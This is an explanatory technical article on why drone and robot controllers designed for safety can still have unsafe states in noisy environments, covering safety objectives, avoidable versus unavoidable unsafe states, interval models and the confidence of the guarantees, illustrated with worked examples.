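# Unsafe states that remain after safe training of control policies in noisy environments

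## Controllers, noise and what "trained for safety" means

A controller is a rule that determines what a machine, such as a drone, car or walking robot, does in each situation. Engineers have several ways to build safety into a controller from the start, some using machine learning and others using calculations from a model of the machine. A controller built in one of these ways can still be unsafe at certain positions and speeds, because wind or other random disturbances make a crash more likely than the designers meant to allow.

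In *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023) computed controllers for a drone that has to fly past buildings to a goal area in wind. In light turbulence, their controller steered the drone along a short but narrow path. In heavy turbulence, the risk of hitting something on that path was too high, so the controller for that case took a longer, safer route. Although controllers like these account for the wind, they can still be unsafe from some positions and speeds. Explaining why requires defining some terms, partly because researchers use the word "unsafe" for two different things.

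### The terms, applied to the drone

The *state* of the drone is the set of numbers that describes its situation at one moment. Badings and colleagues use six, three for position and three for velocity. Velocity is included because a drone flying straight at a wall two metres away is in much more danger than one hovering at the same spot. An *action* is what the controller can choose at each time step, here a push along each of the three axes that changes the velocity. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. "Policy" and "controller" mean the same thing, though Badings and colleagues use "policy" for the simplified model and "controller" for the drone itself. Their policies also depend on the time step, since the best action may change when few steps remain.

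*Process noise* is a random disturbance that changes the state the drone moves to. Badings and colleagues give a version of their drone model with a single axis, which is small enough to work through by hand. If p is the position, v the velocity and u the push, the position and velocity one step later are

p′ = p + v + 0.5u + w₁

v′ = v + u + w₂

where u must lie between −4 and 4. The two w terms are the process noise. A gust of wind enters the sum through them and moves the drone, whatever the controller has chosen.

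*Observation noise* is an error in what the controller senses, and does not itself move the drone. *Correct-by-construction reach-avoid control of partially observable linear stochastic systems* (2021) uses a drone to illustrate how it differs from process noise. Turbulence and imprecise actuators are process noise. If the drone can measure only its position, and only imprecisely, it has to estimate its velocity, and the resulting error is observation noise (which the paper calls "measurement noise"). A controller can cope well with one kind of noise and badly with the other, so testing it in simulated wind doesn't show how well it handles faulty sensors.

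A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, combines these pieces in one model. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action, not on how the drone got there. A real drone has infinitely many possible states, so Badings and colleagues divided the space of positions and velocities into about 25,500 regions and treated each region as one state. Once a policy fixes the action in every state, only chance determines the next state, so each state has a definite probability that a flight starting there avoids collisions.

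A *safety objective* states what that probability has to be. It has a condition to keep, a time horizon and the least acceptable probability of keeping the condition for that long. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, who tested drone controllers computed by the method of Badings and colleagues, required that the drone neither hit a building nor leave the permitted area, with a probability of at least 0.95. In symbols, a policy meets the objective from state s if

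P(s, n) ≥ δ

where P(s, n) is the probability that the policy keeps the condition for n steps from s, and δ is the threshold, here 0.95.

The *horizon* is the number of steps n, and it can determine whether a policy passes a safety threshold. Suppose a drone has a one in a thousand chance of crashing at every step. Over 50 steps, it stays safe with a probability of about 0.951 and passes the 0.95 threshold. Over 64 steps, the same drone in the same wind has a probability of about 0.938 and fails. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, make the related point that a policy that is robust at every time step can still violate safety over a long run, because small errors compound. Badings and colleagues planned for 64 steps, while Pranger and colleagues set no limit.

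A *reach-avoid objective* also requires the drone to reach a goal within the time limit without a collision on the way. Badings and colleagues asked for a probability of at least 0.75 of doing both. This figure and the 0.95 of Pranger and colleagues measure different things. A drone that hovers in a sheltered corner until time runs out meets the safety condition but fails the reach-avoid objective.

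### Forbidden states and unsafe states

A *forbidden state* is itself a violation, such as when the drone has hit a building or left the permitted area. An *unsafe state* is one from which the policy maintains the safety condition with less than the required probability. A drone in an unsafe state may still be in clear air, but its risk of a later violation is too high.

The single-axis model shows that whether a state is unsafe can depend on the policy. Suppose the drone is 5 units from a wall and approaching it at a velocity of 4. A policy that brakes fully (u = −4) moves the drone forward 2 units and brings it to rest 3 units short of the wall. It crashes in that step only if a gust shifts it more than 3 units towards the wall. A policy that coasts (u = 0) moves it forward 4 units and leaves it 1 unit from the wall, still at a velocity of 4. On the next step even full braking carries it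 2 units further, so in calm air it hits the wall. The starting state is the same in both cases and is not forbidden. It is unsafe under the coasting policy, but under the braking policy it is unsafe only if strong gusts are common enough and the drone does badly enough afterwards to bring the probability below the threshold.

At the same spot with a velocity of 10, the drone still moves 8 units forward under full braking, which is far enough to hit the wall. Only a chance gust could prevent the crash.

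Researchers have several names for hopeless states like this. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) uses "irrecoverable" for the state of a car doing 80 km/h one metre from the curb, which cannot stop in time even at maximum deceleration. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses "inevitable collision state" for a state from which every path the aircraft can fly eventually passes through a forbidden state. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car on a slope with an engine too weak to climb back up. They class this car as safe because it has not crashed yet, but also as "unviable" because it will crash later.

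That last choice of words would surprise most readers, and Eisele and colleagues point out that the safety literature uses "safe states" inconsistently. Papers also differ on "unsafe". The paper on the car near the curb uses it only for states that people have declared off limits, such as the curb itself, while *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) also includes the irrecoverable states. "Failure state" is probably the most misleading term. For Eisele and colleagues it is a state the machine must never enter, such as a robot lying on the ground after a fall. For Pranger and colleagues it is any state from which the policy misses the required probability, which may be many steps before anything goes wrong. Comparing the number of "failure states" in two papers therefore requires checking both definitions.

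An irrecoverable or unviable state is bad for every policy, so it reflects the limits of the machine and its surroundings. Whether a state is unsafe also depends on the policy, as the braking and coasting drones show, so a controller can have unsafe states from which a different controller would have met the objective. The drone result depends on this difference.

For the drone, Pranger and colleagues report counts of unsafe states, which are combinations of position and velocity from which the risk ahead is above 5 percent. These are not numbers of crashes or test flights, and they do not measure how much of the map the buildings take up. The counts give every unsafe state the same weight, whether the drone would pass through it on most flights or hardly ever.

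### Three meanings of "trained for safety"

The phrase covers three quite different procedures, and a reader who has to judge a controller should find out which of them produced it.

The most common method is reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error to collect more reward. To make it safe, designers either subtract reward for each violation or limit the expected total of violations. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) describes the second approach as a constrained Markov decision process (MDP). Its limit applies to an average, so it does not by itself cap the risk from each state. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches on an obstacle-avoidance task for a small Crazyflie drone. In simulation, the policy trained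 with penalties sacrificed safety for reward, and larger penalties made training unstable. The policy trained with a limit earned a comparable reward and kept violations rare.

The second procedure makes a proof of safety part of the training loop. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, train a neural network as the policy together with a second network, the certificate, whose values over the state space prove a minimum probability of reaching the target without a violation. The proof covers flights that start in a chosen set of states. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, build the conditions of the proof into the training loss, so that the guarantee holds once the loss reaches zero. Their method worked on systems of up to five dimensions, and the drone's state has six.

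The third procedure is to compute the controller from a model, as Badings and colleagues did. Their algorithm takes the equations of motion and a sample of the noise, and finds the action for each region that gives the best guaranteed probability of reaching the goal without a collision. The guarantee holds for the modelled drone with a confidence that the user chooses in advance. More recently, Schmid, Choi and colleagues (2026) pursued the same aim for larger systems in *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures*, testing a related approach on a twelve-dimensional quadcopter model.

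This third procedure produces a controller by solving an optimisation problem, rather than by trial and error guided by rewards. The paper by Pranger and colleagues, which is about testing deep reinforcement learning, nonetheless tests the drone controllers alongside policies that had learned to cross a slippery grid and to play an Atari skiing game. A learned policy may behave unsafely in a state because it seldom encountered that state in training. This familiar explanation does not apply to the drone, because the algorithm of Badings and colleagues works through every region of the model.

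Pranger and colleagues checked five controllers "specially designed to be safe", each for a different wind strength. They found no avoidable unsafe states at the three lowest strengths, 15 at the second highest and 775 at the highest.

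## Which unsafe states could have been avoided

To assess a controller, first separate the unsafe states that no policy could have made safe from those that a better policy could have. Replacing the controller won't help with the first kind, though a lower speed limit or stronger motors might make them rarer. *Debugging a Policy* (2022) applies the same idea to testing neural policies, counting a situation as a "bug" only if an alternative policy does better.

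### The best that any policy could do

Let Pπ(s, n) be the safety probability P(s, n) under policy π, and let Pmax(s, n) be the highest value that any policy in the model can achieve. With δ again as the threshold, an unsafe state is

- avoidable if Pπ(s, n) < δ ≤ Pmax(s, n)
- unavoidable if Pmax(s, n) < δ.

Both probabilities come from a calculation that runs backwards from the end of the flight. With no steps left, the probability is 1 in every allowed state and 0 in every forbidden state. Forbidden states keep the value 0 throughout. For an allowed state with n steps left,

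Pπ(s, n) = Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) × Pπ(s′, n − 1)

Pmax(s, n) = maxₐ Σ T(s′ | s, a) × Pmax(s′, n − 1)

where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum covers every possible next state. The first line uses the action that the policy chooses, and the second tries every action and keeps the best result. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) also covers the minimum, which is the probability under the worst possible policy.

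Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, used this kind of recursion to find "maximally safe" policies and the set of starting states from which some policy reaches a chosen safety level. The unavoidable unsafe states are those outside that set. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, proved that letting a policy choose at random or use the whole history of the flight does not raise the maximum level of safety. A fixed rule that uses only the current state and the time step does as well as any other, so the recursion covers every policy in the model.

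In an invented example of the calculation, a drone is either in clear air, near a wall or crashed. From clear air, it stays there with probability 0.9 and drifts near the wall with probability 0.1. Near the wall, braking returns it to clear air with probability 0.96, and coasting does so with probability 0.90. Otherwise, it crashes. The table gives the probability that a drone starting near the wall stays safe.

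| Steps | Always braking near the wall (the best policy) | Always coasting near the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.960 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.956 | 0.891 |
| 4 | 0.953 | 0.883 |
| 5 | 0.949 | 0.875 |

For example, the probability of staying safe for two steps from clear air is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.96 = 0.996, so the three-step value for braking is 0.96 × 0.996 ≈ 0.956. With a threshold of 0.95, the state near the wall is an avoidable unsafe state for the coasting policy when the horizon is four steps, but it is unavoidable when the horizon is five, because even braking then falls just below the threshold.

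A state can therefore count as unavoidable even if a crash is unlikely and the policy is partly at fault. Over five steps, the coasting drone crashes about two and a half times as often as the braking one, yet its state counts as unavoidable. By the standard of *Debugging a Policy*, it would still be a bug, since another policy does better. A stricter threshold can also make a controller look better. If the requirement rises from 0.95 to 0.96, the four-step state becomes unavoidable, and the number of avoidable unsafe states falls although the controller is the same. Someone judging a controller should ask for the gap Pmax − Pπ as well as the two counts.

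The maximum also depends on the objective and on the actions available in the model. A drone with finer control than the modelled one might escape from a state that is hopeless in the model. If the objective covers only safety, an unsafe state counts as avoidable whenever the drone could have been safer, even if that meant giving up its task.

One wrong action near a wall can make every state that usually leads there unsafe, so the number of avoidable unsafe states can exceed the number of bad decisions. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain (2026) look for the bad decisions themselves. They use no probabilities and call a state "unsafe" if no policy can guarantee avoiding failure from it, which is a worst-case version of "unavoidable". A "fault" is a safe state together with the policy's action there, when that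 action can lead to an unsafe state. These definitions suit problems where each action has a limited set of outcomes. In a model where a gust of any strength is possible, no policy can guarantee avoiding failure, so every state would be unsafe.

### Testing for avoidability without the recursion

The recursion needs a model with known probabilities. Pranger and colleagues had one for the drone, and their algorithm finds both kinds of unsafe state without querying the policy in every state. Researchers who have only a simulator or a record of collisions use rougher tests. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) rewinds a traffic simulation after a collision and checks whether the car could have avoided it, using human reaction time as a benchmark. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential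 Testing*, distinguish failures caused by an agent's flaws from failures on tasks that even an ideal agent could not complete.

*EvoPlan* (2026) uses a simpler test for a robot moving among people. A collision is avoidable if, just before it, the robot was moving forward and the person was in front of it, less than 1.5 metres away, so that stopping would have prevented contact. If the person came from the side or from behind, the collision is "mixed". Of 1,839 episodes with one navigation policy, 241 ended in avoidable collisions and 455 in mixed ones. A safety filter cut avoidable collisions by 82 percent, to 44, and mixed ones by 35 percent, to 297. No collisions fell into the third category, a person walking into a stationary robot, because the simulator records a collision only when the robot tries to move.

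These tests are weaker than a comparison with Pmax. *EvoPlan* tests one alternative action at the last moment, so it can miss an escape that had to begin earlier. Failing to find an escape does not prove that none exists. In a noisy environment, even a successful escape is weak evidence, because the drone or car may have been lucky. Showing that a state was avoidable requires an alternative that succeeds with at least the required probability over many runs with fresh noise.

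### Why the counts can jump as noise grows

The number of unsafe states can stay at zero over a range of wind strengths and then rise steeply, partly because large gusts quickly become more common as the wind strengthens. Suppose a drone has a wall on one side and its controller restores the same safety margin at every step. A random gust then moves the drone, which crashes if it is carried towards the wall by more than the margin. The gusts follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, a measure of their typical size. If p is the probability of a crash in one step, the drone survives 64 steps with probability (1 − p)⁶⁴.

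| Noise, relative to the first row | Margin in standard deviations | Crash risk per step | Probability of surviving 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.00003 | 0.998 |
| 1.25 | 3.2 | 0.0007 | 0.957 |
| 1.5 | 2.67 | 0.0038 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.023 | 0.23 |

Doubling the noise multiplies the risk per step by about 700 and cuts the probability of survival from 0.998 to about 0.23. To meet a survival threshold of 0.95 over 64 steps, the drone needs a margin of about 3.16 standard deviations, which it keeps until the noise has risen by about 27 percent.

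The threshold can also make the number of unsafe states jump when risk barely changes, because a state with a 0.951 probability of staying safe counts as safe and one with 0.949 counts as unsafe. Many states can cross the threshold at nearly the same noise level. If a policy sends every flight from one side of the map through the same narrow gap, all those flights share the risk of the gap. Once that risk alone exceeds 5 percent, every state whose flights nearly all go through the gap becomes unsafe. These unsafe states are avoidable if there is a safe route around the gap, since the policy then took the wrong route, and unavoidable if the gap is the only way out and waiting is no safer.

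More noise also lowers Pmax, so some states avoidable at one wind strength become unavoidable in stronger wind. The avoidable count can therefore fall as the wind strengthens, and a comparison across noise levels needs both the avoidable and unavoidable counts.

### Longer flights and flights without end

A drone with a constant crash risk p per step meets the threshold δ for flights of up to ln δ / ln(1 − p) steps. For the drone with a one in a thousand risk and a threshold of 0.95, the limit is 51.3, so it meets the threshold for at most 51 steps. A risk ten times smaller allows 512 steps. A count of unsafe states means little without the horizon and the length of a step in seconds.

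Even very small failure rates matter over a long working life. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models an autonomous car whose driving policy can fail only in hazardous situations. In the worst case, where the policy can fail in any of these situations, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 leads to a probability of an accident above 3 percent after 9,100 hours of driving. According to the paper, demonstrating a failure rate of one in a million may be very hard.

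If there is no time limit and every step carries a crash risk of at least some fixed ε > 0, the probability of surviving n steps is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, however small ε is. Gaussian noise produces this situation when the drone has to stay in a limited area. Gusts can be arbitrarily large, so from anywhere in the area there is at least a tiny chance that one throws the drone out. At a risk of one in a million per step, the drone has a 37 percent chance of lasting a million steps and about a 5 percent chance of lasting three million.

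Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes*, proved a more general version in which the risk need not be present at every step. If, for some number of steps m and some ρ < 1, the probability of surviving m steps is at most ρ from every state, then the probability of surviving n steps is at most ρ^⌊n/m⌋.

The argument depends on the fixed minimum. If the drone could fly further and further from the only wall, so that its risk was 0.01 on the first step and halved on each later step, the total risk would never exceed 0.02, and the drone would survive forever with a probability of at least 0.98, even in unbounded noise.

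An absorbing goal also keeps failure from being certain. A state or set of states is absorbing if the system never leaves it, as when a drone has landed and the model treats the flight as over. Suppose that at each step the drone crashes with probability 0.001, lands with probability 0.05 and otherwise flies on. It eventually lands safely with probability 0.05 / 0.051, or about 0.98. If the probability of landing at each step is only 0.01, the drone spends longer in the air and its chance of landing safely drops to about 0.91, below the threshold. Pranger and colleagues set no time limit for their drone, so a state in their finite model can be safe only if a flight from it is likely enough to reach a set of allowed states and stay there forever.

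Bounded noise can have the same effect. If no gust can move the drone more than 2 units and the controller restores a margin of 3 units at every step, the drone never hits the wall. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) studies systems whose disturbances stay within a known limit and where every disturbance within that limit is possible. It shows that such a system has some chance of staying safe forever from at least one state if and only if the safe region contains a "robust invariant set", which no permitted disturbance can push the system out of. A system that starts outside the set can still stay safe forever if it reaches the set without a violation on the way.

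Staying safe for ever then depends on gusts really having a maximum size. Tkachev and Abate took a process that could stay safe for ever with probability 1 and added a small chance, at each step, of a random jump that might land outside the safe region. The probability of staying safe for ever dropped to zero, however small that chance was. No amount of flight data can rule out a gust that occurs once in a billion steps, so a claim of safety without a time limit rests on an assumption about the largest gusts. The assumption matters less over a finite horizon, since an extra risk of one in a billion per step barely changes the probability of staying safe for 64 steps.

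### Count, share, volume and weight

The simplest way to summarize the unsafe states is to count them. A count is useful for comparing two controllers on the same finite model, but it depends on how finely the model divides the state space. Halving the width of every region in all six dimensions of the drone's state splits each region into 64, so the count rises roughly 64-fold even though the drone has not changed.

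Dividing by the total number of states gives a share, which largely removes this problem, but the share depends on which states are counted. For example, adding a large stretch of empty sky to the map lowers the share without making any flight safer. A stricter alternative divides the number of avoidable unsafe states by the number of states that some policy could make safe.

Volume measures how much of the continuous state space is unsafe. It gives the same ranking as a count when all regions are the same size, but the two can disagree when the model uses small regions near walls and large ones in open air. Wu and colleagues use a measure of this kind when searching for a robust invariant set. They spread sample states roughly evenly over the safe region and prefer solutions that score highly across them, which favours a large set.

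Count, share and volume all ignore how often the machine is in each state. Pranger and colleagues tested two learned policies on a grid of 196 states with slippery tiles next to lava, and required that the agent never enter the lava. The policy trained from a single starting state was unsafe in 51 states, or 26 percent, a figure that does not separate avoidable unsafe states from unavoidable ones. The policy trained from starting states all over the grid was safe wherever safety was possible. But if the first policy's usual starting state is one of its 145 safe ones, the agent will never reach any of the 51 from there, because a start that could lead to an unsafe state would itself carry some risk of lava. The policy's share of unsafe starts would then be zero, and the 51 states would matter only if someone placed the agent elsewhere or something pushed it off its route.

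*Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Gupta and Hwang, 2020) divides the possible starting states of a learned controller into safe and unsafe ones, so that an operator can still use a flawed controller by restricting where it starts. Weighting each state by how often flights start there gives the probability that a flight begins in an unsafe state. Weighting each starting state by its actual risk, 1 − Pπ(s, n), gives the crash probability of a typical flight. Laurenti and Lahijanian instead take the lowest safety probability over all permitted starts. This suits an operator who cannot predict where flights will begin, but a single bad state then determines the result.

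Two hypothetical controllers show how much the choice matters. Both run on the same model of 100 states, and every unsafe state is avoidable. Controller A has ten unsafe states, each a small region in a remote corner where flights seldom start but usually crash. Controller B has two unsafe states, both large regions around a common take-off point, where the risk of a crash is just above the limit. Flights that start in any other state carry no risk.

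| Measure | Controller A | Controller B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states | 10 | 2 | B |
| Share of the 100 states | 10% | 2% | B |
| Share of the volume | 2% | 6% | A |
| Share of flights that start in an unsafe state | 2% | 20% | A |
| Crash risk from an unsafe state | 90% | 6% | B |
| Crash risk of an average flight | 1.8% | 1.2% | B |

B has fewer unsafe states than A, but ten times as many of its flights start in one as A's. B still crashes less often overall because its unsafe states are only slightly over the limit, while flights that start in A's unsafe states almost always crash.

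Weighting states by how often the drone visits them during the flight, instead of how often it starts in them, adds another problem because the controller affects the weights. A controller that crashes soon after entering an unsafe state spends fewer steps there than one that keeps flying for longer, so the share of time spent in unsafe states can favour the worse controller. Stronger wind also changes the weights by pushing the drone into states near walls that it seldom visits in calm air, so weights from calm flights can understate the risk on a windy day.

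## Putting wind and other noise into the model

Calculating Pπ and Pmax requires a value for every transition probability T(s′ | s, a). For a drone, these values depend on the wind, and different descriptions of the same wind can lead to different sets of unsafe states.

### Worst case, known distribution or samples

A modeller can take a worst-case approach, which limits how far a gust can move the drone and requires safety against every gust within that limit, or treat gusts as random and calculate the risk. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a review, covers both approaches. Suppose a drone is at rest 3 units from a wall and gusts can move it by up to 4 units. If gusts of more than 3 units come only once in a million steps, a random model would give this state a risk of at most one in a million per step, but the worst-case approach would still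 reject it.

The worst-case approach gives the stronger guarantee if the assumed limit on the noise is right. According to *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), known limits are uncommon in practice, and assuming them makes controllers too cautious. For random models, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* that the true distribution is hard or expensive to measure and may differ from the assumed one.

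A model can also combine random noise with quantities known only to lie within a range. *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drone flying in wind, which is modelled as random, with a mass between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Because there is no information on which masses are likely, the controller must reach the required probability of success for every mass in the range.

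A modeller who treats the wind as random still has to choose its distribution. Many assume a Gaussian because it simplifies the calculations. Badings and colleagues consider this a poor approximation for a drone in turbulence, and their method instead uses samples of the noise from flight records, experiments or a simulator. The method requires almost no assumptions about the shape of the distribution, but it does require that gusts are independent and that their distribution never changes.

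### From continuous motion to a finite model

*Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (Badings, Abate and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, and the 2023 paper on the drone extended it. The method divides the continuous space of positions and velocities into regions to make a finite model, called an *abstraction*. The edges of the regions have to line up with the goal and the buildings, so that no region is partly inside a building. One extra state stands for everything outside the mapped area, and a drone that goes there counts as having failed.

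An action in this model is an instruction to aim for a target point, usually the centre of a region, rather than a fixed push. The controller uses the drone's exact state to calculate the push that would bring it to the target in calm air.

The single-axis drone shows how this works. It has one push per step but two numbers to control, position and velocity, so in general it cannot reach a chosen target in one step. Badings and colleagues therefore group the steps in pairs. From position p and velocity v, the two pushes that bring the drone to position P and velocity V are

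u₁ = P − p − 1.5v − 0.5V

u₂ = p − P + 0.5v + 1.5V

Suppose the target is to be at rest at position 0, and pushes must be between −4 and 4. From position −4 with velocity 2, a push of 1 followed by a push of −3 reaches the target. But the model allows an action in a region only if every point of the region can reach the target. If the region covers positions from −5 to −3 and velocities from 1 to 3, its corner at position −5 and velocity 1 needs a second push of −4.5, which is out of range, so the action is unavailable throughout the region. If the region has the same centre but half the width in both position and velocity, the most extreme push needed is −3.75, so the action is available.

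Under this rule, the drone would reach the same target in calm air from every point in the region, so with wind it ends up at the target plus the noise. One transition probability is therefore exact for the whole region, and dividing up the space introduces no error that grows with the length of the flight. The rule also reduces the number of noise samples needed, because the same samples can be reused for every action by shifting them to its target.

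The model leaves out some of what the drone can do. A real drone may have an escape that the model lacks because it would not work from one corner of a region, so the model's Pmax can be too low. Smaller regions make more actions available but increase the size of the model. If the steps are grouped so that the model records the drone's position only every second step, it can also miss a collision in between.

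### Turning samples into probability intervals

The obvious estimate of a transition probability is the fraction of samples that land in the region. If all 100 samples land there, the estimate is 1.00, although a gust that occurs once in 200 steps could easily be absent from 100 samples. Badings and colleagues instead calculate an interval that contains the true probability with a confidence of at least 1 − β, where the user chooses β. If M of the N samples miss the region, the lower end of the interval is the value of p that solves

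Σ C(N, i) (1 − p)ⁱ pᴺ⁻ⁱ = β / (2N), summed from i = 0 to M

and the upper end is the value that solves

Σ C(N, i) (1 − p)ⁱ pᴺ⁻ⁱ = 1 − β / (2N), summed from i = 0 to M − 1.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. The lower end is 0 if every sample misses, and the upper end is 1 if none does. The first sum is the probability of at most M misses if the true transition probability is p. The lower end is the value of p at which this probability is only β / (2N).

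When all the samples land in the region, M is 0 and the first equation simplifies to pᴺ = β / (2N). With β = 0.01 and 100 samples, p¹⁰⁰ = 0.00005, so the lower bound is about 0.906. With 3,200 samples it is about 0.996. Hoeffding's inequality, a more general formula for the same purpose, gives only 0.837 and 0.971. Badings and colleagues found that their formula gives much tighter bounds for probabilities near 0 or 1, while Hoeffding's is slightly better in the middle of the range. Their formula suits safety work because collision risks are usually near 0.

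An *interval MDP* is an MDP with these ranges in place of single probabilities. To find a safe policy, the algorithm assumes the worst probabilities the intervals allow and picks the action with the best result under that assumption. In an invented example, 100 samples for one action land in three regions, and β is again 0.01.

| Next region | Chance of staying safe from there | Samples | Interval | Worst-case probability |
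|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | 1 | 93 | 0.780 to 0.991 | 0.78 |
| Near a wall | 0.9 | 4 | 0.002 to 0.173 | 0.06 |
| Inside a building | 0 | 3 | 0.001 to 0.156 | 0.16 |

The algorithm first gives each region its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the worst region, until the total is 1. The building reaches its upper bound of 0.156, and the rest goes to the region near the wall. The guaranteed chance of staying safe is about 0.84, while the plain fractions would have given 0.97. With 3,200 samples in the same proportions, the guarantee would rise to about 0.95, even though the wind and the drone are the same. A low guarantee can therefore mean that the action is dangerous or that there are too few samples.

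### The drone benchmark

The benchmark drone combines three copies of the single-axis model, one for each direction, which gives it six state variables. Engineers call the single-axis model a double integrator because the push changes the velocity and the velocity changes the position. The drone starts at rest at position (−14, 6, −6) and has to reach a box about 27 units away, 4 units on each side, without hitting an obstacle. It has 64 steps, which become 32 after grouping.

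Badings and colleagues divided the state space into 25,515 regions, each with its own target point. An action is allowed in a region only if every point in the region can reach the action's target, which leaves an average of about 48 actions per region. For the wind, they used the Dryden gust model, a standard description of turbulence, at a low and a high setting. They started with 25 noise samples and kept doubling the number, up to 12,800, to see how many it took to guarantee a 0.75 probability of reaching the goal without a collision. They set the confidence parameter to 0.01 for each interval.

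The controller took the longer route only at the high setting, so the wind model affected the choice of route as well as the estimate of risk. A controller computed for light wind may send the drone through a gap that it should avoid in strong wind.

Badings and colleagues then tested whether the intervals were useful by building a second model for high turbulence, with the same regions and actions but with plain fractions (point estimates) as its probabilities. For each sample size, they computed a controller from each model and simulated 10,000 flights with it. The controllers from the point-estimate models succeeded much less often than those models had predicted. With the interval models, the simulated success rate was never below the guaranteed one, and the guarantee reached 0.75 with 3,200 or more samples.

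The point estimates probably failed because the algorithm searches for the action that looks safest. An action with a 5 percent collision risk shows no collisions in 25 samples about 28 percent of the time. With dozens of actions available, the algorithm tends to pick those whose risk the samples understate, so its errors don't average out.

The simulated flights are good evidence that the intervals made up for the shortage of samples, but they are no evidence that the Dryden model matches the wind at a particular site, because the samples and the test both came from the same kind of simulated turbulence. The figure of 0.75 applies only to a single starting state, while the later count of unsafe states by Pranger and colleagues covers all 25,517 states of their version of the model.

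### A docking test with stronger noise

A smaller benchmark in the same papers shows how a guarantee changes as noise grows. One spacecraft must dock with another within eight steps while staying inside a permitted corridor. The state has two position and two velocity variables, and the noise is Gaussian. Badings and colleagues ran the test with the original noise and again with ten times the covariance, which makes a typical disturbance about 3.2 times as large.

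| Samples | Guaranteed, original noise | Simulated, original noise | Guaranteed, tenfold covariance | Simulated, tenfold covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 1,600 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

With the original noise, the simulated success rate is 1.00 throughout, so the low guarantees at 25 and 100 samples come from the lack of data. With the stronger noise and 1,600 samples, the guarantee of 0.62 is close to the simulated 0.65, so more samples could add little, and most of the shortfall comes from the noise. Someone who sees only a low guarantee cannot tell which of these is the cause, so it is worth asking for the simulated rate and the number of samples too.

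The loss is large even though the method accounted for the stronger noise. A competing method, which fixed all its pushes in advance instead of adjusting them as the spacecraft drifted, did worse. Its simulated success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.19, compared with a predicted fall from 0.88 to 0.40.

### How much confidence the drone's guarantee has

Badings and colleagues aim to guarantee a probability of 0.75 for the drone "with high confidence", but give no overall figure for that confidence. With a β of 0.01, each interval has up to a 1 percent chance of being wrong. The model has many intervals, and the proof of the guarantee requires all of them to be right.

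Their Theorem 2 handles this with a union bound, which adds up the error probabilities of all the intervals. The guarantee then holds with a confidence of at least 1 − α, where

α = β × (number of actions) × (number of states).

For the drone, α is 0.01 × 25,515 × 25,516, or about 6.5 million. The statement is trivially true for any α above 1, since confidence is never below zero.

Corollary 3 in the same paper gives a smaller value for a regular grid. On such a grid, a transition probability depends only on where the region lies relative to the target, so many intervals are identical and count only once. If the grid has rᵢ regions along dimension i, then

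α = β × ((2r₁ − 1) × … × (2r₆ − 1) + number of actions).

Each factor 2rᵢ − 1 is at least rᵢ, so the product is at least 25,515 and α is at least 0.01 × 51,030, or about 510. Neither result gives any overall confidence in the drone's guarantee.

The intervals are more reliable than their label suggests, because they use the formula for the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for estimating a proportion, with β / N in place of β. At 3,200 samples, the error probability of each interval is at most 0.01 / 3,200, or about three in a million. This still isn't enough, because these bounds add up to more than 2 for any grid that divides all six dimensions. With 12,800 samples, this argument could give an overall confidence of at most 47 percent.

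For a satellite that had to approach another while avoiding a third, the same paper does the calculation properly. The model had 158,125 regions, in a grid of 11 × 23 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5. To reach an overall confidence of 95 percent, Badings and colleagues worked backwards from α = 0.05 with Corollary 3:

β = 0.05 / (21 × 45 × 9⁴ + 158,125) ≈ 7.86 × 10⁻⁹.

With 3,200 samples, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.56, and simulations gave 0.74.

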